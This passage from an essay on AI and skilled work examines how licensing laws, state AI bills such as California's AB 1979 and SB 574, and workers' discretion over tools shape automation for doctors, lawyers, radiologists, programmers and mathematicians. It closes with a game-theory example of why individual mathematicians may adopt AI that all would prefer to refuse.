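Some licensing laws exclude machines by allowing only human beings to hold a licence. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), only a licensed natural person may practise medicine in that state, so an AI system may not diagnose or treat a patient. A licensed physician may still use AI as a tool, and need not see the patient in person as long as remote care meets the standard that careful physicians would follow.

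The same program can therefore be legal or illegal to use, depending on whether a licensed professional signs its output. A clinic breaks the law if it sends a program's readings of chest X-rays straight to patients, but not if a radiologist reviews and signs each one first. Requiring a signature does not protect the number of radiologists' jobs, however. If each radiologist used to read 50 X-rays a day and can sign 200 with the program's help, the clinic needs a quarter as many radiologists for the same number of patients.

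The work reserved for lawyers is less clearly defined. Practising law without a licence is a crime in most US states, but courts have struggled to define what practising law includes. In *California SB 574*, the lawyer Fraser (2026) traces the difficulty in California back at least a century. In 1922 a court there approved a definition that covered giving legal advice and drafting contracts, whether or not the matter came to court. Later courts allowed unlicensed people to prepare documents as a clerical service, and perhaps to give general instructions for filling in forms. But more than fifteen years ago, a court decided that software was practising law when it suggested how a particular customer should complete certain court papers.

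The threat of prosecution alone can stop a product. In 2023 the start-up DoNotPay planned to have a chatbot tell a defendant in traffic court what to say, through an earpiece. Its chief executive, Joshua Browder, dropped the plan after state bar officials, by his account, warned that he could go to prison.

All these rules restrict people who serve others. They generally leave a person free to treat her own rash or write her own will, even with a chatbot's help.

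### How occupations get licences, and what a licence is worth

Carollo and colleagues recorded when US states began to regulate more than 250 occupations between 1870 and 2020. Licensing laws covered about 5% of the workforce in 1950 and over 20% by 2020. For nine large occupations, the probability that a state regulated the occupation rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years after practitioners there founded a professional association.

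People may found an association because they already expect to win a law, so the association may not have caused the whole increase. But the result fits other evidence that practitioners wanted protection from competitors. During the mass migration from Europe, immigrants of each nationality tended to settle in particular places and take up particular jobs. Carollo and colleagues used these patterns to predict which occupations in which states would face the most new competition. States were more likely to regulate those occupations, and after they did, fewer immigrants entered them at the same level of predicted competition.

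States were more likely to license an occupation, and did so earlier, if the work was complex or a mistake could seriously harm a customer. Over time, however, licensing spread to simpler and safer jobs. Some states began with certification, which protects only a job title. An uncertified translator, for example, can still translate but can't use the title "certified translator". More than half of the certification and registration rules in the data later became licensing rules, and states seldom repealed licensing rules.

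Blair and Chung (2024), in *Licensure as a Credential*, measured how much a licence protected workers from unemployment when employers were cutting jobs. Before COVID-19, 4.3% of unlicensed workers and 1.5% of licensed workers in the United States were unemployed. Afterwards the rates averaged 6.5% and 2.7%, so unemployment rose by about one percentage point more among unlicensed workers.

Licensed workers differ from others in ways such as being more likely to have degrees and government jobs, so Blair and Chung compared workers in the same industry and adjusted for education, union status and a measure of ability. They also used differences between states' licensing rules. For example, a person who remodels bathrooms needs a licence in Massachusetts but not in neighbouring New Hampshire. After these adjustments, the licensed workers' advantage was 0.82 percentage points in the COVID-19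 recession and 1.11 points in the recession that began in 2007. In their main summary, Blair and Chung report that unemployment rose 27% less among licensed workers, though elsewhere they give a range of 27% to 37%.

The advantage came from fewer layoffs, and licensed workers did not take lower wages in exchange. But a recession reduces the amount of work available, whereas automation leaves the work to be done and has a machine do it more cheaply. By the cost rule, a licence that raises pay without restricting the machine could make its holders more exposed to automation.

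### The sedation machine

Johnson & Johnson designed Sedasys to do part of an anaesthetist's work. The machine gave patients propofol, a fast-acting sedative, during colonoscopies and examinations of the upper digestive tract. Too much propofol can stop a patient's breathing, and under its US label, only people trained in general anaesthesia should give it. Sedasys tracked the patient's oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure, and regularly prompted the patient to squeeze a handset. It reduced or stopped the drug if the patient failed to respond or their oxygen fell. The doctor and nurse carrying out the examination could run it without an anaesthetist in the room.

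The American Society of Anesthesiologists fought the machine for years, arguing that it could not replace an anaesthetist's skill or handle an emergency. In 2009 a panel of advisers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, voted 8 to 2 in favour of approval. But the FDA rejected Sedasys in 2010. Johnson & Johnson appealed and won approval in May 2013, but hospitals could use the machine only for the two kinds of examination, on healthy adults, and for no more than moderate sedation. They also had to have an anaesthesia professional immediately available.

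A procedure with Sedasys cost about $150, while an anaesthetist could cost as much as $2,000. Contrary to the cost rule, few hospitals bought the machine, and in March 2016 Johnson & Johnson announced that it would stop selling it because of poor sales.

Anaesthetists' resistance may have contributed. Approval came four years after the panel's vote, and a hospital that must keep an anaesthetist close by saves less by using a machine. But the FDA had good reason of its own to be careful with a drug that can stop a patient's breathing.

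Buyers also had reasons not to want the machine. Many of the doctors who perform colonoscopies preferred deeper sedation than Sedasys could legally provide. Insurers often paid the anaesthetist separately, so a clinic that bought the machine paid for it while the insurer kept the saving. Some clinics also earned money from anaesthesia services. The cost rule depends on the buyer of the machine also paying the worker, which was often not the case here.

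We can't tell from the sales record how much each of these causes contributed to the failure of Sedasys. It was not clearly a victory for a skilled profession, because the profession failed to prevent approval and the buyers' own reasons might have been enough to make the machine fail.

### A licence for the machine

A state creates a licensed monopoly, so it can also open that monopoly to machines. In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which an AI system from Doctronic would renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The state ran the trial through a regulatory sandbox, a scheme that suspends some rules for a limited time. The trial covered about 190 common drugs and excluded opioid painkillers and other controlled drugs. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the system could renew prescriptions without a doctor's review. Utah did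 not need doctors' consent for the trial, and the Associated Press reported in July that doctors were wary of it.

The American Medical Association, which represents US doctors, wants only people to be licensed as physicians. It announced a policy on this in November 2026 under the title *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*.

The American Medical Association (AMA) is more flexible about what AI may do. In Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), the physician Azra Bihorac describes a framework that the AMA published on 13 October for AI that takes over clinical functions. A system would be given authority only on the basis of evidence, and would keep it only while it performed well. The AMA calls this permission licensure, but a footnote limits it to "a defined clinical capacity" and excludes a licence to practise medicine. Under a second document,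 published on 29 October, developers would be liable for the AI's design, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the judgement they can meaningfully exercise. The AMA has in effect conceded that machines may take over some of a doctor's tasks, and is now trying to set the conditions.

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, would go much further. Its model bill, revised in September 2026, would let a state license a company to provide medical care through AI. The most advanced kind of service could diagnose, treat and prescribe without a person supervising each case. A new company would receive a provisional licence for two years, then a full licence if its system did at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider".

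Several clauses would take power from existing licensing boards. If the state did not decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically get a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. No other board could restrict reliance on the new services, and any rule that substantially narrowed what those services may do would need approval from two-thirds of an advisory board appointed by the governor. The bill would also limit some damages for companies in a sandbox, and the doctor each company named as medical director would not be automatically liable for what the AI did.

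Legislators introduced earlier versions of the bill in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and neither passed. Bihorac objects that a board can ask a physician to explain a choice and can discipline her, whereas under the bill a state could only fine the company or take away its licence. She also points out that the bill criticises the economic interests of the traditional professions while serving those of AI companies. Both objections are fair, but neither supports the claim about skill. Whether a machine may prescribe depends on a vote in a state legislature, where doctors are one interest group among several.

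### Review, override and reserved tasks

Many states are instead writing laws that keep a person involved when an organisation uses AI. These laws differ greatly in how much control they give that person. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026) sorts them into four classes.

| Class | What the worker gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple human review | Some part in the decision | Virginia law, 2025: "human involvement" in critical criminal justice decisions |
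| Worker in command | Authority to reject or change the output | Federal Right to Override Act, proposed in 2025 for healthcare workers |
| More weight for human evaluation | The duty to gather independent evidence | California bill SB 947, 2026, on decisions about employees |
| Protected functions | Named tasks that AI may not do | Illinois bill, 2026: nursing assessments, care plans, triage and others |

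Requiring human review is the weakest protection because the review can be very quick. Washington now requires a physician to review any decision by an algorithm that would deny a patient a healthcare benefit. If a review rule is badly written, a physician could satisfy it by approving hundreds of denials in an afternoon. Texas prohibited using algorithms to deny benefits, which leaves much less room for such rushed approvals. Khan warns that under some bills, even a cursory review exempts a business from disclosing that it used AI.

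A right to override gives the worker discretion over each case, but it works only if she can use it without being penalised, which is doubtful for someone in the sepsis nurse's position. An early version of California's SB 1011, a bill on critical infrastructure, would have stopped companies from using performance measures that push workers to accept the AI's advice. Legislators later removed that language, though the bill still gave workers "unimpeded authority" to override.

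Tasks reserved by law for licensed workers come closest to a veto on automation, since an employer cannot lawfully give them to a machine even if every worker wants it to. Workers do not hold this veto themselves, and they cannot sell it as the typographers sold theirs. It also covers only the reserved tasks, so a hospital that cannot automate triage can still automate the scheduling and records around it, and then employ fewer nurses.

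Someone must also take the blame when the machine is wrong. Khan cites the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a worker who is held responsible for a system's failure. A rule that only requires a person to sign can put her in this position by making her liable without giving her the time or authority to avoid it.

### What California signed and vetoed

California allows a direct comparison between occupations because Governor Gavin Newsom decided on AI bills for clinicians, lawyers and employees in general at the same time. Unions had pressed him to sign nine AI bills and said his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. They got seven, Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*. Newsom vetoed the other two, which would have protected healthcare workers, on 30 September 2026.

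| Group | Signed | Vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | AB 1979: AI may not independently do work that requires a licence, and clinicians keep their own judgement | AB 2575: protection for clinicians who override AI |
| | SB 503: duties to reduce bias in clinical tools | SB 903: limits on AI in mental healthcare |
| Lawyers | SB 574: no delegating the practice of law to generative AI | |
| Employees in general | No firing or discipline by AI alone, notice when AI causes mass layoffs, limits on surveillance | |

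The main new law for clinicians, AB 1979, requires clinics and hospitals to take reasonable steps to let licensed staff use their own judgement when a program advises on a patient's care. The version the Medical Board of California analysed in August also barred them from using AI to direct unlicensed staff in work that requires a licence. Without such a rule, a clinic might replace a nurse with a cheaper worker who follows instructions on a screen, as an airline might do with the first of the three mechanics' tools.

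Licensed professionals did not all support the bill, which is surprising if one expects them to defend their own territory. A union, the California Nurses Association, sponsored it, and the state's labour federation supported it. The California Dental Association opposed it, and the California Radiological Society opposed it unless legislators amended it. Perhaps many dentists and radiologists saw themselves as buyers of AI, since they often own their practices. The Medical Board, which licenses doctors, stayed neutral. The hospitals eventually dropped their opposition, and the California Hospital Association's *AB 1979* gives their final position as neutral.

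The lawyers' bill followed a series of court filings containing material invented by AI. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) describes a California lawyer who filed a brief written with ChatGPT in which 21 of 23 quotations were fabricated. One researcher had found 1,641 legal decisions involving invented material from AI, most often false citations. The bill requires lawyers to take reasonable steps to check what AI produces. A much broader sentence provides that a lawyer "shall not delegate the practice of law" to generative AI. California Courts' *California lawmakers pass bill governing lawyers' use of AI* (2026) confirms that this sentence was in the version that passed.

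Fraser wrote before the vote that this sentence could threaten the sale of AI legal tools in the state. If drafting a contract is the practice of law, a lawyer who asks a program for a first draft may have delegated it, even if she checks every word. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes the rule more mildly, saying that lawyers may not *fully* hand over core legal work. Courts may have to decide which reading is right. On Fraser's reading, the law would preserve lawyers' work by taking away their freedom to adopt a tool. That freedom is half of what the common claim says professionals have.

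Other employees gained rules on how employers may treat them, but no tasks reserved for people. According to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to fire or discipline someone, and a person must verify the system's findings when it assists in the decision. An employer may still replace a worker with a machine, although another new law requires it to disclose when AI has caused a mass layoff. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the health company Kaiser Permanente, told Johnson that the signings were "a big win". Because her voice is hoarse, she has struggled with software that scores her empathy. The new laws may help if her employer tries to discipline her over a score, but they do not require that a person answer the calls.

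This difference supports the third premise, at least for licensed professionals. The law now bars employers and client firms from leaving certain nursing and legal tasks to a machine, but it does not reserve any call-centre tasks for people. California could write the rule for clinicians in one sentence because the licensing laws had already listed their work, whereas translators have no such list.

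The vetoes show the limits of the protection. AB 2575 would have protected clinicians from punishment for overriding an AI tool. Assemblymember Liz Ortega, who wrote the bill, told Capitol Weekly that healthcare workers get the blame if they follow a faulty system and risk retaliation if they override it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an early version would also have stopped a developer or hospital from escaping liability by arguing that a worker had failed to override the machine.

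Hospitals opposed the bill, complaining in the California Hospital Association's *AB 2575* that it would have barred them from taking action against a worker even when a patient was harmed. Ortega replied that clinicians would still have had to meet the normal standard of care. Newsom objected more narrowly that the state's Labor Commissioner lacked the expertise to settle disputes about clinical standards, as Bihorac reports in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026).

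Newsom vetoed SB 903 because he thought its restrictions were too broad. The bill would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but required a licensed professional to interpret the result. He objected to requiring direct approval even for routine screening, and invited legislators to try again.

California's clinicians therefore have a legal monopoly that excludes machines, but little new protection against an employer who wants them to follow a machine's output. A hospital must let a nurse use her own judgement about sepsis. If it later gives her worse shifts for overriding the machine too often, she must rely on older laws or her union.

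### Barbers and petrol attendants

A US barber's licence, like an anaesthetist's, makes unlicensed competition illegal. Translators study for longer than barbers but have no such protection in most of their work. In this comparison, the power to exclude competitors comes from the law rather than the length of training.

It is less clear how well a licence would protect barbers from a machine, because no machine yet competes with them for haircuts. They did lose shaves to an earlier device, the safety razor. Minnesota passed the first state law to license barbers in 1897, and Gillette began selling safety razors with disposable blades in 1903. The law stopped unlicensed people from shaving customers for money, but it did not stop men from shaving themselves. Men started to shave at home, and shaving shrank to a small part of the barber's trade.

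New Jersey law protects the job of petrol station attendant, which takes about a day to learn. In 1949 the state legislature made it illegal for stations to let drivers fill their own tanks, so every station needed an attendant. State rules called for attendants to have one working day of supervised practice. Oregon ended a similar ban in 2023, which left New Jersey as the only state with a statewide ban on self-service.

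The law protected the attendants more strongly in one respect than it protects anaesthetists or lawyers. New Jersey drivers could not legally pump their own petrol at a station, whereas people may defend themselves in court without a lawyer. The third premise is therefore wrong if it means that only skilled workers can have the legal power to keep a machine out.

The attendants do not seem to have won the ban themselves, however. Other station owners lobbied for it in 1949, when Irving Reingold was undercutting them with a large self-service station. Drivers then got used to the service. In a 2022 Rutgers-Eagleton poll, 73% of New Jersey residents preferred to have someone else pump their petrol. By then the station owners' association wanted to allow self-service, partly because its members could not find enough attendants. The ban survived because voters liked it, but their support protects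 attendants less securely than a union contract or a professional board would.

The ban on self-service petrol also did little for attendants' pay. Workers can resist a machine without earning a rent, and the reverse is also possible. A licence can raise wages because it limits competition for the job. The petrol ban kept the task for people but let almost anyone do it, so a station could easily replace an attendant who asked for much more money with another person, though not with the customer.

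### Whether the power is justified

Defenders of licensing first argue that it protects customers who can't judge a practitioner's skill. A patient can't easily tell a good anaesthetist from a bad one, and by the time she finds out it may be too late. Vaheesan and Pasquale, in *The Politics of Professionalism* (2018), argue that critics overlook such benefits, and that licensing can also give workers stable incomes and some independence from large companies. In *New Laws of Robotics* (2020), Pasquale applies this thinking to machines, arguing that AI should complement professionals, not replace them. He also thinks it should always be possible to identify who made, owns and controls a system, so that someone is accountable for it.

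The history of licensing gives this view some support. Carollo and colleagues found that states were quicker to license work in which mistakes are dangerous. Accountability was also useful in the case of the invented quotations. The lawyer's licence did not make him check his brief, but it meant that the court could fine him and the bar could discipline him.

Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor, criticises how licensing works in practice. For *The Licensing Racket* (2025) she attended meetings of state licensing boards and concluded that they are too strict about letting people in and too lenient with practitioners who harm the public. In an earlier study of 1,790 boards, she found that the law required 85% of them to have a majority of members from the occupation they regulate. A board of doctors deciding whether a machine may practise medicine would have a conflict of interest. Allensworth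 does not want to abolish licences for doctors, and her criticism is compatible with a stricter system run by people from outside the profession.

There are signs of restriction even in medicine, where the safety argument is strongest. The blog Conversable Economist quotes figures from the economists Joshua Gottlieb and Sean Nicholson. Between 1980 and 2025, the US population grew by 50% and the number of people over 64 by 140%, while first-year places at traditional medical schools grew by only 34%. In 2025 there were 2.3 applicants for each place. The United States has 2.7 practising physicians per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.8 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. These numbers do not prove that doctors deliberately kept the profession small. But patients who cannot get an appointment gain little from doctors' high standards. They might also benefit most from automated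 prescription refills.

The safety argument also assumes that a person catches the machine's mistakes. Mia Bonta, who wrote AB 1979, cited a 2023 experiment that casts doubt on this assumption. Clinicians diagnosed certain disorders correctly 73% of the time without help, but only 62% of the time with advice from a deliberately biased AI model. A licensed reviewer may copy the machine's errors and still make it look as though someone had checked. If AI systems come to make fewer mistakes than their reviewers, the case for reserving the task for licensed people will have to rest on accountability, which a state could also impose on companies through liability and insurance.

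The harm licensing does to other workers is the most awkward problem for the claim about automation. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long argued that licences make it too hard to change occupations or move to another state. Morris Kleiner and Ming Xu found that workers with a licence were 24% less likely than others to change occupation in the following year, and that licensing kept out newcomers, whether they were employed or unemployed. Blair and Chung had earlier estimated that licensing reduces the number of people working in an occupation by 17% to 27%.

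A claims examiner who loses her job to a program may have to spend a year and several thousand dollars before she can legally cut hair. If she has children and no savings, she will probably look for unlicensed work, as will other workers displaced by machines. Their competition will push wages down, as it did in hand-loom weaving when the spinners moved into that trade. Licensing protects barbers from machines, but more immediately from workers like her.

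## Professionals who choose their own tools

A licence determines who may do a piece of work, but usually not which tools they use. People who say that professionals can adopt or resist a machine mostly mean this everyday discretion over tools. The doctor who leaves the skin program unopened has it, while the nurse who must answer every sepsis alert has only part of it. If professionals have much more of this discretion than other workers do, that supports the third premise. It is not enough to establish the fourth, because thousands of separate decisions about tools may not produce the outcome the profession wants.

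### How much say workers report

In *Worker Voice in America* (2019), Kochan, Yang and colleagues asked whether American workers had lost interest in having a say at work or had less say than they expected. Jobs for the Future's *The American Job Quality Study* (2025), a survey of more than 18,000 US workers, about 16,000 of them employees, asked a similar question about new technology. Employees rated how much influence they had, alone or with their co-workers, over new software, AI tools or robots in their jobs, and how much they should have. A "voice gap" means that an employee has less influence than they think they should. Employees also said whether they were free to decide how to do their work.

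| Education | Free to decide how to do their work | Less say over new technology than they should have |
|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 64% | 53% |
| Some college, no degree | 67% | 55% |
| Associate (two-year) degree | 66% | 57% |
| Bachelor's degree | 76% | 55% |
| Graduate degree | 81% | 55% |

Employees with graduate degrees were 17 percentage points more likely than the least educated to feel free in how they worked. On new technology, the two groups were only two points apart, with the more educated group slightly more dissatisfied. Professionals do seem to have more freedom in their daily work, as is usually assumed, but it is doubtful that they have more say in the choice of machines.

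However, the voice gap measures the difference between the influence workers have and the influence they want, so workers with equal gaps can have very unequal influence. A lawyer who has some influence and wants a lot is one step short of what she wants, as is a cleaner who has none and wants a little. *The Worker Voice Gap* (Hertel-Fernandez and Kochan, 2026) found that workers with a union had larger gaps over technology than those without one, partly because they wanted more input. This doesn't show that unions leave workers with less say.

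Employees as a whole have little influence over new technology. According to Gallup's *Employees With Influence on Tech Adoption Are More Satisfied*, which uses the same survey, 12% had a lot of influence and 25% had some, while 71% thought they should have at least some. The question covers influence that workers have together as well as alone, so a union's bargaining rights should count.

In health care, 66% of employees felt free to decide how to work, which is below the average of 71% and close to the 63% in retail. In both industries, 59% wanted more say over technology. Hospitals employ porters and billing clerks as well as surgeons, so these averages don't describe doctors specifically. The figures also leave out the self-employed, including doctors and lawyers who own their practices and probably have the most control.

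Professionals sometimes have less formal protection than workers with less education. Equitable Growth (2026) reports that less educated workers were more likely to say that union provisions on automated management and surveillance covered them. A warehouse worker whose contract includes such provisions may have stronger grounds to object to being timed by a machine than an engineer without a union.

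### Who hands work to AI agents

Surveys and WORKBank record what workers say about their influence and what they want. In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) looked for evidence of what people had actually done. They collected about 888,000 "skill files" from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A skill file gives an AI agent written instructions for a particular task, so writing one takes more commitment than asking a chatbot a question. The researchers measured how closely the descriptions of these files resembled the official descriptions of nearly 18,000 tasks, then averaged the results for each occupation.

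Computer programmers had the highest score, 0.191, against an average of 0.11. Oral surgeons had the lowest, 0.041, and dermatologists and dentists were near the bottom with roofers and carpet installers. Much of this difference arises because an agent on a computer cannot do physical work such as pulling teeth or laying carpet.

The score rose with pay among occupations that require a bachelor's degree but fell with pay among those that require a master's degree or more. After adjusting for how much of each occupation's work AI tools could help with, a doubling of pay was associated with a rise of about 0.025 in the first group and a fall of about 0.013 in the second.

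Highly paid professionals may be able to hand over more of their work but choose not to, or their work may be too hard to write down as instructions. Lee and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. They suggest watching what happens as agents improve. If these occupations still lag once the technical obstacles are gone, choice becomes the better explanation.

The measure is biased toward technical work, because people who publish on GitHub are mostly technical and write instructions for work they know. A low score for dermatologists may mean only that few dermatologists publish files there. The index also doesn't distinguish between writers who were eager to automate a task and those whose managers insisted on it. The three occupations below differ in this respect.

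### Radiologists

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, should be a good example of professionals who can choose their own tools, because they have long training, a licence and the sole authority to sign the report. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop modern neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because machines would outdo them within five years.

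Radiologists control only part of the process. The hospital or radiology practice buys the software. Many programs run automatically on every suitable scan, and some move urgent cases to the top of the radiologist's list, so she cannot always decide whether a program runs or in what order she works. She does decide what the report says, and she may disagree with the program. Unless she is a partner in the practice that buys the software, her position is closer to the sepsis nurse's than to that of the doctor with the skin photograph.

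In a 2024 survey of 572 members of the European Society of Radiology, about 48% said they were using AI. Some of the others presumably did not want to, while some worked in departments that had not bought any. The figure does not distinguish between these two groups.

Demand for radiologists still grew. Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress in 2025 that US training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places that year and that radiologists' average pay had reached $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. By then US regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology. The New York Times reported the same year that the Mayo Clinic, which had bought or built many such tools, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

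Patients had more scans as the population aged and imaging improved. Radiologists also do much besides reading scans, such as advising other doctors and performing procedures. Many of the programs looked for a single condition, so they could help with a radiologist's reading but were a poor substitute for it. These conditions explain the figures better than successful resistance by radiologists does. Strong demand can protect even workers who have no say in automation, as it did the young women who would once have become telephone operators.

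The organiser of a service can reduce professionals' work without leaving the decision to each of them, as happened in a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, which included more than 105,000 women, a program scored the AI group's mammograms for risk. Only the highest-risk images went to two readers, and the rest went to one. The number of readings fell by 44%, while the screening found more cancers. A radiologist still looked at every image and could overrule the program, but no individual radiologist could change the protocol for her own patients.

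Whether that leads to job losses depends on how many images are waiting to be read. A country short of radiologists can use the saved hours immediately, while one with a surplus could employ fewer radiologists.

### Programmers whose employers require AI

Programmers take years to become good at their work, and until recently many could find another job quickly. But they need no licence, few belong to a union, and their employers usually own the code they write. If skill gave workers control over their tools, programmers should have had a lot of control.

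Several employers have required their staff to use AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told his staff that using AI was now a basic expectation. The company would ask about it in performance reviews, and teams that wanted to hire would first have to show why AI could not do the work. That August Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had given his engineers about a week to start using AI coding tools. He called those who hadn't to a Saturday meeting and fired some who had no good reason.

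Larger companies used gentler methods. Business Insider reported in 2025 that a Microsoft executive had asked managers to consider AI use when judging employees' performance, and that from 2026 Meta would assess its staff partly on what they achieved with AI. Tasmin writes in *Mathematicians need to act* that a friend, a software engineer, said he could not avoid ChatGPT and keep his job. Much of his work was now reading and maintaining poor code that a model had written.

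Executives announced these cases or reporters found them, so they aren't a guide to how common such rules are. But they show that an employer can overrule a skilled worker on the choice of tool as easily as the mill owner overruled the mill hand.

The employer can also be wrong about the tool. In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well. The programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they were allowed to use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. A programmer who realised at the time that AI was slowing her down would have had trouble persuading her manager, and perhaps her colleagues.

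The tools have improved much since, and many programmers want them. When METR tried to repeat the experiment, between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Required use and voluntary use therefore look the same in the figures. A programmer who likes the tool loses nothing she cares about when her employer makes it compulsory, but she hasn't made the decision, and she would find out how much control she had only if she changed her mind.

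### The mathematicians' dispute

Academic mathematicians have more freedom than either group. Nobody sells their theorems by the piece, and no manager tracks how often they use a chatbot. In Windows on Theory's *Math after AI*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak explains that researchers form communities that set their own standards and run their own journals. The university pays their salaries but largely accepts the community's judgement of their work, and tenure protects those who have it. Of all skilled groups, mathematicians should therefore be the most likely to be able to choose how AI changes their work.

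The question became urgent in August 2026, when OpenAI published ten new results in mathematics and computer science. One was an example of a non-sofic group, an infinite structure that no finite structure can approximate. Mathematicians had been looking for such a group for years. Tasmin, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, estimated that the ten results cost roughly $2,000 and wrote the essay *Mathematicians need to act* in response.

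In the essay, Tasmin asks mathematicians not to work for AI companies, check proofs for them or accept their free subscriptions. Tasmin also asks them to stop using language models to prove new theorems, at least until the profession has agreed on norms. "The use of a technology is always a choice," Tasmin writes, arguing that mathematicians should make that choice collectively.

The case rests on the view that mathematics is for human understanding. People have to go on doing the work because they learn a subject largely by struggling with it. Refusing a machine that proves theorems would make no sense if the aim were to accumulate as many as possible. Doctoral students begin with fairly easy extensions of known results, the kind of work models do best. Models also give researchers a reason to keep their ideas secret. Tasmin describes an unfinished proof that would take another person three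 to six months and 70 pages to write up. A model given the idea might do it for about $200.

Tasmin argues that mathematicians are unusually able to refuse AI because they have little profit motive to use it and the world can wait for their results. The essay contrasts them with a doctor who would be wrong to refuse a program that let her see twice as many patients and diagnose them correctly more often. This complicates the common claim, because a doctor's freedom to ignore a program depends partly on the program not being much better than she is. Once it clearly is, her duty to patients, and eventually the legal standard of care, will push her to use it. Mathematicians escape this pressure because leaving a conjecture open for another decade harms no one, which is rather unusual for skilled work.

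Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, had argued five months earlier that mathematicians should "own" AI rather than fight it. He directs an institute that promotes these technologies, and admits that this may make him complicit in the disruption. He thinks AI is here whether mathematicians like it or not, but that they can still decide what to do with it. He asks whether it would be so bad if AI helped them prove things they have wanted to know for a century. He worries more about jobs than about theorems, because universities employ mathematicians largely to teach engineers and other students, and engineering departments will not need courses that ignore the tools their graduates use.

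Avigad also describes a group of mostly young researchers who began working in early 2024 on a computer-checked version of a famous proof about packing spheres in eight dimensions. They used AI themselves and welcomed help from AI companies. One company, Math Inc., contributed for a while, then stopped communicating and finished the proof in secret with its own system. Nobody had doubted that the theorem was true, and the group had wanted to understand the proof better and build up material for later work. Math Inc. afterwards agreed to share credit and help improve the code. The researchers could freely choose their own tools and had some influence over what happened afterwards, but they could not stop someone else from finishing first.

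Barak's essay answers a different opponent, the mathematician Max Weinreich, who had called for total opposition to "artificial mathematics". Weinreich wanted departments to reserve some jobs for people who avoid AI and to give more credit for AI-free papers. Barak, who has worked at OpenAI, replies that anyone who cares about the uses of mathematics cannot ignore discoveries made with AI. He doubts that AI-free mathematics could survive as an academic field, and thinks rejecting AI completely would be unwise even in recreational and competitive mathematics. He expects people to go on teaching, asking questions and making sense of what machines find.

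He also asks whether an AI-free paper could cite a result that someone else had proved with AI. This may be the hardest practical problem for mathematicians who want to abstain. Mathematics is cumulative, so if they refused to cite such results, they would have to avoid more of the literature each year or prove more of it again by hand. If they cited any true result, however it was proved, they would still depend on AI.

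Tasmin's essay argues that the companies need mathematicians to check their proofs and lend them prestige. This was partly true in August. The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* describes how Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard helped write a readable version of an earlier OpenAI result, because the models' explanations of the hard steps were poor. But programs such as Lean can check proofs, which reduces the need for human referees. Other mathematicians were willing to help. Two mathematicians whose earlier papers the non-sofic example relied on soon published a simpler version that built on it. Jacob Tsimerman announced that he would join OpenAI to work on safety when he received the field's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize.

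Tsimerman helped to organise a meeting of about 40 people at OpenAI's offices that month, and told the Post that mathematicians had no consensus on what they wanted. More than 3,000 had signed the Leiden Declaration, but even a heavy user of AI can support its call for responsible use and proper credit. Meanwhile, people outside the field were producing results. A start-up founder told ChatGPT to "do a breakthrough", and kept prodding it until it refuted a hypothesis about flows in networks. An Anthropic employee asked a model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a famous maths problem, and after similar prodding got a new finding on a related problem.

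The journalist John Horgan ends *Should Machines Replace Mathematicians?*, a Scientific American column he wrote when computers were mostly checking proofs, by questioning his own title, because "should" implies that mathematicians have a choice. He thought that if machines could replace mathematicians, they probably would, as they had replaced cashiers and travel agents, and that what mathematicians wanted might not matter. But machines don't always replace workers when they can. Petrol attendants in New Jersey still have jobs that a machine could have ended long ago, because they are protected by a law that binds every petrol station, and no similar law protects mathematicians.

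### Why each may adopt what both would refuse

In a second essay, *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, Tasmin calls for a moratorium on using language models to prove new theorems and describes the obstacle as a problem of cooperation. Tasmin uses an invented example of two mathematicians to show how decisions that are sensible for each person can be disastrous for all.

Suppose Anna and Boris are competing for research posts. If both refuse to use AI, they have equal chances and enjoy their work, and each has a well-being of 10. If both adopt it, their chances are still equal, but each must publish far more papers and spend the day checking a machine's output, so each has a well-being of 6. If only one adopts it, that person wins most of the posts and has a well-being of 13, while the other has 3.

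| | Boris refuses | Boris adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna refuses** | 10 each | Anna 3, Boris 13 |
| **Anna adopts** | Anna 13, Boris 3 | 6 each |

Anna doesn't know what Boris will do, but she gains 3 units by adopting either way. If he refuses, she gets 13 by adopting and 10 by refusing. If he adopts, she gets 6 by adopting and 3 by refusing. Boris faces the same choice, so they both adopt and get 6 each, although both would have preferred the 10 each they would have got if both had refused. Nobody forced them to adopt, but in the sense that matters for the common claim, they chose only their tools and not the outcome.

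An unenforced promise won't help, because each still gains 3 by breaking it. A binding rule helps if the penalty is more than 3. With a penalty of 4, adopting alone is worth 9, less than the 10 from refusing, and adopting alongside Boris is worth 2, less than the 3 from refusing. Giving up the freedom to adopt gets them the result they wanted, since both now refuse, keep their 10 and never incur the penalty.

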